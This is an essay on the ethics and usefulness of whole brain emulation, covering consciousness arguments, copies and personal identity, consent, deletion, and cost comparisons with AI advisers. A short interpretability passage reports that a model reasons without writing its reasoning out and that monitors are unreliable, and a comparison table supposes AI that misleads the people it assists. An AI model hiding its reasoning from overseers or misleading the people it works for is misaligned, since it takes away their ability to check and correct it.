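A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, and this depends mainly on whether it is conscious. A botched emulation that thought nothing like Ruth would still have moral status if it was in pain. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. It also allows that moral status could have grounds other than consciousness, so an unconscious emulation might deserve some consideration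 too.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument that a brain made of silicon would be conscious.

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain works exactly as the brain does but has no experiences.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. Then replace another, and continue until only chips remain.
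3. The person's behaviour never changes, because each chip does what its neuron did. But the result is the silicon copy, so consciousness must have disappeared along the way.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, a single neuron made the difference. An experimenter could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron for its chip and back. No known law of nature has a jump like this.
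5. If it faded, someone halfway through might watch a basketball game and see faint pink while insisting that the shirts were bright red. They would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything they felt.
6. Both possibilities are hard to believe, so the silicon copy is probably conscious after all.

The argument assumes that the chips are perfect. If neurons do something that no computer can calculate, nobody could make such a chip. And a real emulation would only approximate the brain it came from.

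Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, looks for an option between steps 4 and 5. Nobody can say which grain's removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap, and consciousness might have a similarly vague boundary. If so, halfway through the replacement there would be no fact about whether the person still had the original vivid experience, but they would definitely not have a fainter one. The person would therefore never see pink while claiming to see red, and no single neuron's replacement would end the experience.

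This reply requires consciousness to be a pattern of activity across the whole brain that only living tissue can have. It also requires that borderline cases of consciousness exist, which many philosophers think is impossible. Mogensen concludes only that people should be less confident that silicon can be conscious, which seems fair.

Chalmers expects most people to be convinced once they have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally. They probably would be, but step 3 guarantees normal behaviour whether or not these people are still conscious. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests building a human emulation and asking whether it feels conscious. This test has the same problem, because an accurate emulation would say yes whichever theory of consciousness is true, just as the original person would have.

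### Integrated information theory and biological views

Integrated information theory (IIT) assigns each system a number, Φ (phi), that measures how much the whole system constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. According to the theory, a system with a higher Φ is more conscious. Two people in conversation influence each other far less than the neurons within each brain do, so IIT counts them as two minds rather than one.

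Φ depends on a system's physical parts, not its software. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer. Because a transistor connects directly to only a few others, while a neuron connects to thousands, they suspect that a computer running a brain simulation would divide into many tiny systems, each with very little Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that looking at the simulated neurons instead of the transistors would not change this, because the simulated neurons affect one another only through the processor.

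*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory (IIT) to pairs of very small systems. In each pair, one system is a simple computer that reproduces everything the other does. According to IIT, the two would still not have the same experience, whatever function the computer was reproducing.

IIT allows for conscious machines. Chips with the same physical connections as neurons might have a high Φ, so an operator could perhaps choose whether an emulated person was conscious by choosing the hardware. Someone who wanted to survive as an emulation would choose brain-like chips, while someone who wanted advice without the moral complications would choose ordinary ones.

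One awkward consequence of integrated information theory (IIT) is that a person moved from brain-like chips to an ordinary computer would lose nearly all consciousness but still describe the view from the window. Bostrom and Shulman reject IIT because they think a good theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness at all. Tononi and Koch also accept that a light sensor wired to one bit of memory has a minimal experience, which many people will find hard to believe.

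Biological views tie consciousness to living tissue. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to answer Chinese messages. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, and pointed out that even a set of water pipes could follow the same program. More recently, Seth defended the biological view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, suggesting that consciousness may depend on things a computer would lack, such as metabolism and the way living things maintain themselves.

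Chalmers replies that nobody understands how neurons produce consciousness either, so the mystery gives no reason to favour neurons. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, and consciousness could be like either. Kanai and Ma (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that critics must therefore name the feature that a simulation lacks. They conclude that if consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation, anything with the same organisation has it too, but they do not claim to have shown that emulations are conscious.

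While it is unknown whether emulations would be conscious, the cautious assumption depends on the decision. An operator loses little by assuming that an emulation can feel pain and trying not to hurt it. But someone who gives up their last good months to be preserved in time, assuming that the emulation will be conscious, could lose those months for nothing.

### Two copies from one scan

Suppose the laboratory starts two copies of Ruth on the same morning, in separate buildings. Both remember her childhood and expect to go home to her house. One spends the next year on moral philosophy, and the other takes up painting and loses interest in the law.

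| View | What Ruth's survival requires | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Her living brain or body | Ruth is dead | Ruth is dead |
| Psychological | Memories and character that continue from hers | Ruth survives | Both continue her equally |
| Closest continuer | The same, with no equally good rival | Ruth survives | Neither is Ruth, on the usual version |
| Pattern | The same mental organisation, wherever it occurs | Ruth survives | Both are Ruth, at least until they diverge |

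The psychological view has trouble with the second copy, because the philosopher and the painter are not the same person as each other and so cannot both be the same person as Ruth. The closest-continuer view avoids this problem, but it makes Ruth's survival depend on whether a technician presses a button in another building. Derek Parfit suggested giving up the demand for identity. On his account, Ruth has what matters in survival twice over, even though she is not identical to either copy.

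The pattern view seems too broad in what it counts as the same person. If someone had a perfect twin with the same memories and thoughts, killing one of them would still kill somebody. Chalmers uses a case like this to show that having the same organisation does not make two people one.

The bodily view faces a version of the chip argument. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Ruth's brain each month for 100 months, and she carries on working throughout. It is hard to name the month in which she dies. If she survives that, she should also survive the same replacement over a few hours, and perhaps all at once. Defenders of the bodily view can answer that the intermediate stages keep her alive, just as a ship remains the same ship while carpenters gradually replace its planks.

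Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to have one and considers gradual replacement the safest method. That method is not available for a preserved brain. In a 2009 survey, 931 professional philosophers considered a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent that the person dies. The rest were undecided or gave other answers.

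Whether the copies are Ruth or new people affects whether the operators have their consent. Ruth signed the consent form, but new people would only remember signing it.

### Consent given before death

Scanning a living person's brain would kill them, and Sandberg compares it to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Scanning someone who has already died avoids that problem, although planning a death so that the brain is well preserved can still mean dying earlier. Donors also cannot know what they are agreeing to. Ruth might sign a form in 2030 that allows "research and consultation", and in 2070 an operator might want to run a hundred copies of her for ten years each, remove their fear of death and sell the results.

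A more detailed form would help by letting Ruth limit the number of copies, forbid any editing of her character and name someone to enforce the terms. But a form cannot cover uses that nobody has thought of, and it cannot bind the copies if they are new people. The operators should therefore run one copy briefly, explain the plan and ask again, so that the person who will do the work has at least a chance to refuse.

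Even this consent could offer little protection. If a copy refused, the operators could restart it from the scan and ask more persuasively, and the new copy would not remember refusing. They could also search for an unusually obliging volunteer and make thousands of copies. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent does not reliably protect digital minds in such cases, even minds as capable as an adult human's. To prevent these abuses, an outside body would have to record every request and treat one copy's refusal as final for all copies.

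*Sims and Vulnerability*, an article on the ethics of creating emulated minds, argues that several competing institutions would protect emulated people better than one central authority. Competition might be weak at first, because few organisations could afford the tens of thousands of chips needed to run each emulated person, so someone who wanted to leave one operator might find no other able to take them.

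### Stopping, storing and deleting copies

An emulated person's right to stop working means little if they are switched off when they stop. At $40,000 an hour, running one emulated person at human speed costs about $350 million a year. An operator who promised retirement to a hundred advisers would owe about $35 billion a year until computing became cheaper.

Pausing emulated people costs far less than running them. One person's 5 petabytes of data fit on about 250 large hard drives, and the person experiences no passage of time while in storage. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that they can receive benefits later, and the same could work for emulated advisers. But, as with preserved brains, a person paused for 50 years must rely on the organisation that promised to wake them.

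Deletion is harder to judge. Sandberg points out that death is usually bad for several reasons: it may involve suffering, and it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. For an emulated person, these harms can occur separately. Deleting a copy after an hour while keeping the original scan resembles forgetting an hour, but deleting it after ten years destroys ten years of memories, friendships and changes of mind that no other copy has. By common-sense morality, the later deletion would probably count as killing someone, and on the bodily view even the one-hour copy was a separate person.

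The methods for making long reflection more reliable therefore have a moral downside. A thousand-year relay of copies that each run for ten years produces a hundred people, each with a decade of life that the next one lacks. On Bostrom and Shulman's view, running the same copy twice to check for hardware errors would also produce twice as much experience, including any pain.

### Early emulations that go wrong

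The first human emulations will probably contain mistakes, some of which could make the emulated person suffer. For example, a fault that stopped the brain from damping its own activity might cause something like a seizure, or terror that isn't about anything in particular, and the person might be unable to tell anyone.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma goes through several million subjective years of confusion before her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis, and about another million before she can think clearly. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Early operators could not afford it, since a million years at human speed would cost about $350 trillion at the price above. But a few terrible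 hours would be cheap, and a laboratory might repeat them many times while adjusting its model.

Sandberg thinks there would be a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations, and is unsure whether researchers could store one and try to make a better version. Storing it seems better than deleting it, because storage stops any suffering and leaves repair possible. Researchers could also agree in advance to pause an emulation whenever its activity resembled severe pain or panic, and to restart it only after finding the cause.

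Testing on animals first would reduce the number of human failures but could make animals suffer instead. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by a principle of analogy, which means assuming that an emulated mouse may suffer as a real one would. He suggests giving it virtual painkillers or leaving out its pain system. Either would spoil some of the most useful tests, because researchers usually check an animal's memory by teaching it to fear something. They could teach it to expect food instead, but they would then learn less about whether the emulation handles fear correctly. Removing pain from an emulated human adviser could also change their views on suffering.

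### Centuries of work for other people

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's creators wrong her while making her safe and useful. The creators deceive her about whether she is in a test, watch her thoughts, confine her, alter her beliefs, make her work without pay and destroy many of her copies.

An adviser's operators would be tempted to do much the same. They might restart copies to show them arguments in a different order, monitor them for changes in character and control what they read. Unlike Emma, an adviser could agree to some of this beforehand, as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the real drug. But an agreement to centuries of such treatment would be hard to take seriously, since no one has lived through anything like it.

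Isolation would be a problem even if the operators were kind. To an emulated person running at five times human speed, a friend's one-minute story would seem to take five minutes. Gizmodo raises the question of whether emulated people should have a right to run in real time so they can take part in ordinary society. If an adviser reflected for a thousand subjective years at that speed, 200 calendar years would pass and everyone the adviser had known would probably die.

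Other emulated people could keep the adviser company, but each companion would also need to consent and have a life worth living. Operators could let copies of the adviser discuss anything except the question they were working on, so that their verdicts stayed independent. This would be difficult to enforce because the copies would think about little else.

A ten-year term would be much easier to defend than a thousand-year one. A volunteer can roughly imagine ten years of demanding work, with time off, visits from family and a guaranteed life afterwards. The operators would also get most of what they need, because short runs seem more trustworthy than very long ones.

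### When a prediction becomes a person

Having an AI predict what someone would conclude might avoid these problems, since nobody has to run an emulation of the person, but that depends on how the AI makes the prediction.

An AI could use what it knew about judges, or about people in general, to predict that Ruth would oppose torture. This would not create a person, any more than a friend's guess about her opinion would. Predicting what she would believe after ten years of argument is much harder, because each change of mind depends on earlier ones. If the AI found no shortcut, it might have to work through her thoughts in order. If it did this by tracking every neuron, it would be running an emulation of Ruth as part of its own reasoning. Bostrom and Shulman use the term "mind crime" for the abuse of beings that an AI creates within its own mind.

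Between these extremes, an AI might track Ruth's beliefs, moods and memories without modelling any neurons. On Kanai and Ma's account, matching Ruth's words is not enough to create her experiences, because a table of prepared answers could match everything she said without having the internal organisation that produced it. But nobody knows how much of that organisation a being needs to feel something. According to IIT, even the neuron-by-neuron version would feel almost nothing on an ordinary computer, and on Searle's view it would feel nothing.

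There could be very many such beings. To estimate how likely Ruth was to reach a certain conclusion, an AI might simulate her reflection many times with small variations. It would need roughly 1,000 runs to get within about three percentage points. If each run covered ten years, the AI would have created 10,000 years of experience to answer one question, and it would have no further use for the simulated people.

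Designers could forbid an AI to model anyone's brain in detail, but without an accepted theory of consciousness, they would have to decide how much detail was too much. A strict limit would also make the AI worse at predicting what people would conclude after long reflection, which Christiano's definition and similar proposals require. Where an accurate prediction would require something close to an emulation, it would be better to run the emulation openly, because the emulated person could then refuse the work or ask to stop.

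## What emulated people add to AI systems and living people

An emulated person would combine human values with abilities that otherwise only software has, such as restarting from a saved state. But living people and AI systems can provide most kinds of judgement sooner and far more cheaply. Emulated people will probably arrive too late to help develop AGI unless governments halt its development for years. They could still be useful long afterwards for checking whether people's values have changed in ways that people today would reject.

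### The claimed advantages

An emulated adviser would have human values because engineers would copy them from a human brain, without having to describe them. A stored scan would be a record of a present-day person that later persuasion could not alter. It would also allow the repeated trials and very long reflection described earlier.

| Advantage | Living people | AI systems | Emulated people |
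|---|---|---|---|
| Human values by construction | Yes | No | Yes, if the copy is accurate |
| A record that persuasion cannot alter | No | Yes, if archived | Yes |
| Repeated trials from the same start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking time beyond a lifetime | No | Yes | Yes, if the update rules are accurate |

Only emulated people could have all four. The combination matters for questions such as what a particular person would conclude after 200 years of thought. A living person or an AI has the advantages needed for most other questions.

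The argument that an emulated person would have human values because they are copied from a human brain depends on how engineers make the copy. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* contrasts copying a brain's structure with training a network to imitate words or brain activity. The network has to extrapolate how the person would behave in unfamiliar situations, whereas a structural copy would calculate the response as the brain does. However, current plans use machine learning to fill in whatever the scan doesn't show, and each gap filled this way reintroduces some extrapolation.

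Even a perfect copy has only one person's values, so a copy of a cruel person would also be cruel. *3. Uploading*, an essay on ethics and AI, points out that uploads would not be aligned with humanity or with each other, because humans are not aligned with each other.

The most distinctive advantage of emulated people seems to be that their views can be stored where nobody can influence them. Suppose AI-written news gradually convinces people between 2030 and 2060 that privacy doesn't matter. A poll in 2060 would find few complaints. A copy of someone who died in 2030 could hear the arguments for the first time and say whether they were convincing. A diary from 2030 would show what its writer thought then, but couldn't respond to new arguments. A language model archived in 2026 could respond at almost no cost, but its answer would be a prediction based on what people had written.

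The record would need protection against tampering. After scanning a brain, a laboratory could publish a short digital fingerprint of the data, which anyone could later use to check that the file was unchanged. The fingerprint would not reveal tampering during the scan or in a model later built from the data.

### Emulated experts as trusted workers

The most common proposal for using emulated people soon is to run fast copies of trusted AI safety researchers. The dialogue on davidad's plan presents this as a third option, besides slowing AI down and making living researchers more productive.

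*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the cost of an emulated expert with the cost of hiring the same person alive. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. If the computer costs $40,000 an hour and the emulated expert thinks at one to five times human speed, an hour of their thought costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much. This assumes that they work around the clock. If they need rest and work only eight hours in every 24, an hour of their work costs 120 to 600 times as much.

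AI is cheaper still, by a factor of around a million on the memo's estimate, because a current model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, whereas an emulated person would need several hours. The memo also estimates that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of that capacity could run 20 emulated people if each needed 20,000 chips, or seven to ten on the safer assumption of 40,000 to 60,000 chips each.

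Timing is a bigger problem than cost. If emulation comes two or three years after superintelligence, other systems will already be doing the safety research that the emulated experts were supposed to do. According to the memo, an upload with slightly wrong update rules could also be "effectively drunk or insane", and so unable to help.

A more ambitious proposal is to start with an emulated person and gradually make them more intelligent, in the hope of producing a superintelligence with human values. Everyone else would have to stop improving ordinary AI in the meantime, even though it would be easier to improve than an emulated person. The memo also suggests that the effects of such a large increase in intelligence would probably be harder to interpret in a brain than in an AI whose design is controlled by engineers.

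These objections apply to the years around AGI. The memo does not cover a long reflection in the more distant future, when the economics could be quite different. If the hourly price of running an emulated person halved every three years, it would fall from $40,000 to about $40 in 30 years. AI would presumably get cheaper too, but cost would no longer be a reason to prefer living philosophers. Cheaper computers would not resolve the doubts about the update rules.

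### Emulated people as a reference for human values

Researchers could study an emulated person rather than employ one, and use what they learned about human values to design AI. The memo argues that they could learn most of this from cheaper sources. Language models have learned a great deal about moral reasoning from human writing. Researchers can also interview living people, without a brain scan that would kill them. If neuroscientists discover how brains form values, they will probably do so long before anyone completes an emulation.

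For questions about what people value now, this seems right. Interviewing 1,000 people for ten hours each would cost $2 million even at $200 an hour, the same as running one emulated person for 50 hours. The interviews would also show how much people differ, which emulating one person would not.

Interviews are much less informative about what people would conclude after decades of thought, because the people being interviewed don't know. An emulated person has an advantage here, but according to the memo, long reflection is also the hardest thing to emulate, speed up and test. The conclusions are therefore unlikely to be ready in time to guide the first superintelligent systems, though they could guide later decisions, provided that earlier decisions leave those options open.

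### Whether AI is easier to inspect

The memo expresses doubt that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI. One reason is that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have put far more effort into designing and testing it.

Recent results in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, only partly support this. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full understanding of its models' mechanisms, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could help within 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising. Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, but they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

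Such tools are increasingly needed because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to its thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

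Some more encouraging evidence appears in *I Can See Everything*, where thezvi discusses a preliminary estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that about 90 per cent of the units examined in one language model have one main job. thezvi considers this important but thinks some of the excitement about it was overdone. Researchers who knew what each part does would still have to work out what the parts do together, which is also the difficulty with a connectome.

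An emulation, like an AI system, is software, so its operators could record every simulated neuron, change one and run the same minute again. AI is clearly easier to inspect than a living brain, but its advantage over an emulated brain is mostly practical. Experiments on language models cost far less, and researchers have years of practice running them. Many tests on an emulated person would also be wrong without consent.

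On the other hand, people have long experience of one another. A participant in the dialogue on davidad's plan observes that human minds usually fail in recognisably human ways. A colleague can notice that someone is paranoid or exhausted without examining their brain. This experience would be less useful if an error in the emulation caused a kind of failure that no living person has had.

### Questions whose answers nobody can check

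*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. An AI can practise on huge numbers of mathematical problems and learn which attempts worked, because a computer can check the proofs. Nobody can mark its answers to questions like how much future generations matter. An AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it has good moral judgement.

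If the gap lasts, it is a good reason to keep humans involved in decisions about values, but a weaker reason to emulate them. Living people can already provide human judgement, and an emulated person would also have no known correct answers to check their judgements against. The gap could also narrow before the first emulation is ready.

### Building emulations while AI development is halted

Emulated people could matter much more if governments stopped AI development before superintelligence and used the time to develop emulation. The memo treats this possibility as the strongest argument for funding emulation research now, and estimates how much an earlier start would help.

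Let T be the number of months needed to build an emulation, Δ the number of months that early funding saves, and h the chance each month that the halt collapses. The funding makes a difference only if the halt lasts long enough for the faster project but not for the slower one. The probability of this is approximately:

V = hΔe^(−hT)

Here e^(−hT) is the chance that the halt survives for T months, and hΔ is the chance that it collapses in the following Δ months. If h is very small, the halt will probably last long enough anyway. If h is large, it will probably collapse before either project finishes. V is greatest when h = 1/T, so that the expected length of the halt equals the building time. Substituting this into the formula gives the greatest possible gain:

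V = Δ/(eT)

The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12. The maximum gain is then 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent. The table shows the results for halts of different lengths.

| Expected length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 36 months | 72% | 0.6% |
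| 120 months | 90% | 0.2% |

Making the halt last longer helps far more than speeding up the research. Extending its expected length from 12 to 36 months raises the chance of finishing in time by 35 percentage points.

The 12-month schedule is also hard to reconcile with a halt, because it relies on superintelligent AI to do most of the research. If the halt prevented superintelligence, emulation might take decades, but early funding would be worth more because AI would not soon make the work redundant. If emulation took 20 years and early funding shortened that by one year, the greatest gain would be 1/(2.718 × 20), or 1.8 per cent. The halt would have to last about 20 years, or longer if an emulated adviser needed several years to think.

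Nothing like this has happened yet. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 to improve safety and security. Six weeks is barely enough time to do the chemical preparation for one brain scan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for laws that would limit AI's role in improving itself and control the pace of development.

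A halt would also need to cover altered emulations. If one company ran only faithful copies of people while a rival gave its copies a much larger working memory, the rival would probably get more work done. After a few rounds of such changes, the minds doing the work might have little in common with the people they came from.

### Whether early funding is worthwhile

The memo estimates the total benefit of $100 million using a gain of 0.3 per cent instead of the maximum of 0.9. It gives a 10 per cent chance that emulated people would be useful for safety, and a 10 per cent chance that politics would then allow a halt. It assumes that if both held, having emulations in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of three in a million.

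If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, that is equivalent to saving 24,000 lives at about $4,000 each, which is cheap compared with most public spending. According to the memo, the investment is still probably not cost-effective, presumably because other work on AI risk looks better. Every number in the calculation is a guess, and if two of them were a third as large, the cost per life would rise to nearly $40,000.

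Smaller sums look like better value, because by the same method $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, so a sudden large increase in funding would take years to spend well.

Schons argues for funding on grounds that don't depend on AI risk. A brain emulation would let scientists study disease and consciousness in a model that is as easy to manipulate as other software but much closer to real biology. This could justify work on flies, fish and mice even if emulated humans are never used as advisers.

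### Whether emulation research would speed up dangerous AI

Some opponents argue that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds completely, because a project that stopped halfway would make AI more powerful without producing a trustworthy human mind. Before researchers can emulate a whole person, they will learn to emulate parts of brains, such as a small region or the way one type of neuron learns. AI developers could use these results immediately, since a learning rule taken from the brain is useful to them as long as it works. But no one should trust an emulated person until nearly every human feature is in place.

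This would be hard to avoid. A secret project would need many specialists for many years, and some would leave and take their knowledge with them. A project that tried to copy the brain without understanding it would still have to build models of small parts to test its methods. Researchers could leave out the learning rules, but an emulated person who couldn't learn would be little more useful than existing language models.

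Some kinds of brain research carry less risk because they produce less that AI developers can use. A connectome, or wiring map, does not show how neurons learn, and some people who worry about this risk still support making connectomes. Research on brain preservation gives AI developers even less they can use.

The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward by about 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. It credits neuroscience with 3 per cent of progress in AI and treats $100 million as 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 per cent of a year, or about 0.8 days. To judge neuroscience's contribution, the memo classifies 20 major advances in AI. Neuroscience strongly influenced only two of them, both before 1990, and had no meaningful influence on 13.

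This history does not fully answer the objection. Neuroscience may have contributed little because nobody has yet understood enough of a brain to copy anything valuable from it, and successful emulation research would change that. An average of 0.8 days can also hide a rare but large effect, such as a one in 2,300 chance of bringing AI forward by five years.

AI is currently advancing so quickly by other methods that brain research has little time to affect it. The objection that brain research could help someone build dangerous AI would be much stronger during a halt to AI development. Governments would probably enforce a halt by restricting computing power, and a learning method as efficient as the brain's could let someone build dangerous AI within the limits. Research towards emulation would therefore be most dangerous during a halt, which is also when emulated people would be most useful.

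### Living people, AI and emulated people compared

| | Living people with AI assistance | AI alone | Emulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an hour's thought | About $200, plus the AI | Usually far less than $200 | $8,000 to $40,000 |
| When available | Now | Now, and improving quickly | Perhaps two to three years after superintelligence |
| Main reason for trust | Long experience of other people | Extensive testing and partial inspection | Values copied from a human |
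| Main reason for doubt | The AI could mislead them | Training may have given it the wrong values | The copy could contain hidden errors |
| Legitimacy | Voters can choose and replace them | Depends on the people who approve its use | Depends on who chose them and who runs them |

For decisions about AI in the next ten years, living people with AI assistance are the best of the three options. According to the memo, people might trust an emulated person for social or political reasons, but this would probably add little when living people can do the same job. That seems right, since voters can remove a minister, whereas an emulated adviser would be a copy of a dead volunteer, controlled by whoever owned the computer. Some people might trust a copy of a respected judge more than an AI, but most would presumably rather ask a living judge.

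Relying on living people is risky because the AI helping them might also change what they want. A government in 2060 could guard against this by starting fresh copies of 20 people who died around 2030, explaining what had changed and asking what they thought. At $40,000 an hour, ten hours with each would cost $8 million in total, and sessions this short would largely avoid the problem of faulty update rules. If the copies disapproved, living people would have a reason to re-examine how their views had changed. It would not prove that society had gone wrong, since people from 1830 would object to much that people now value.
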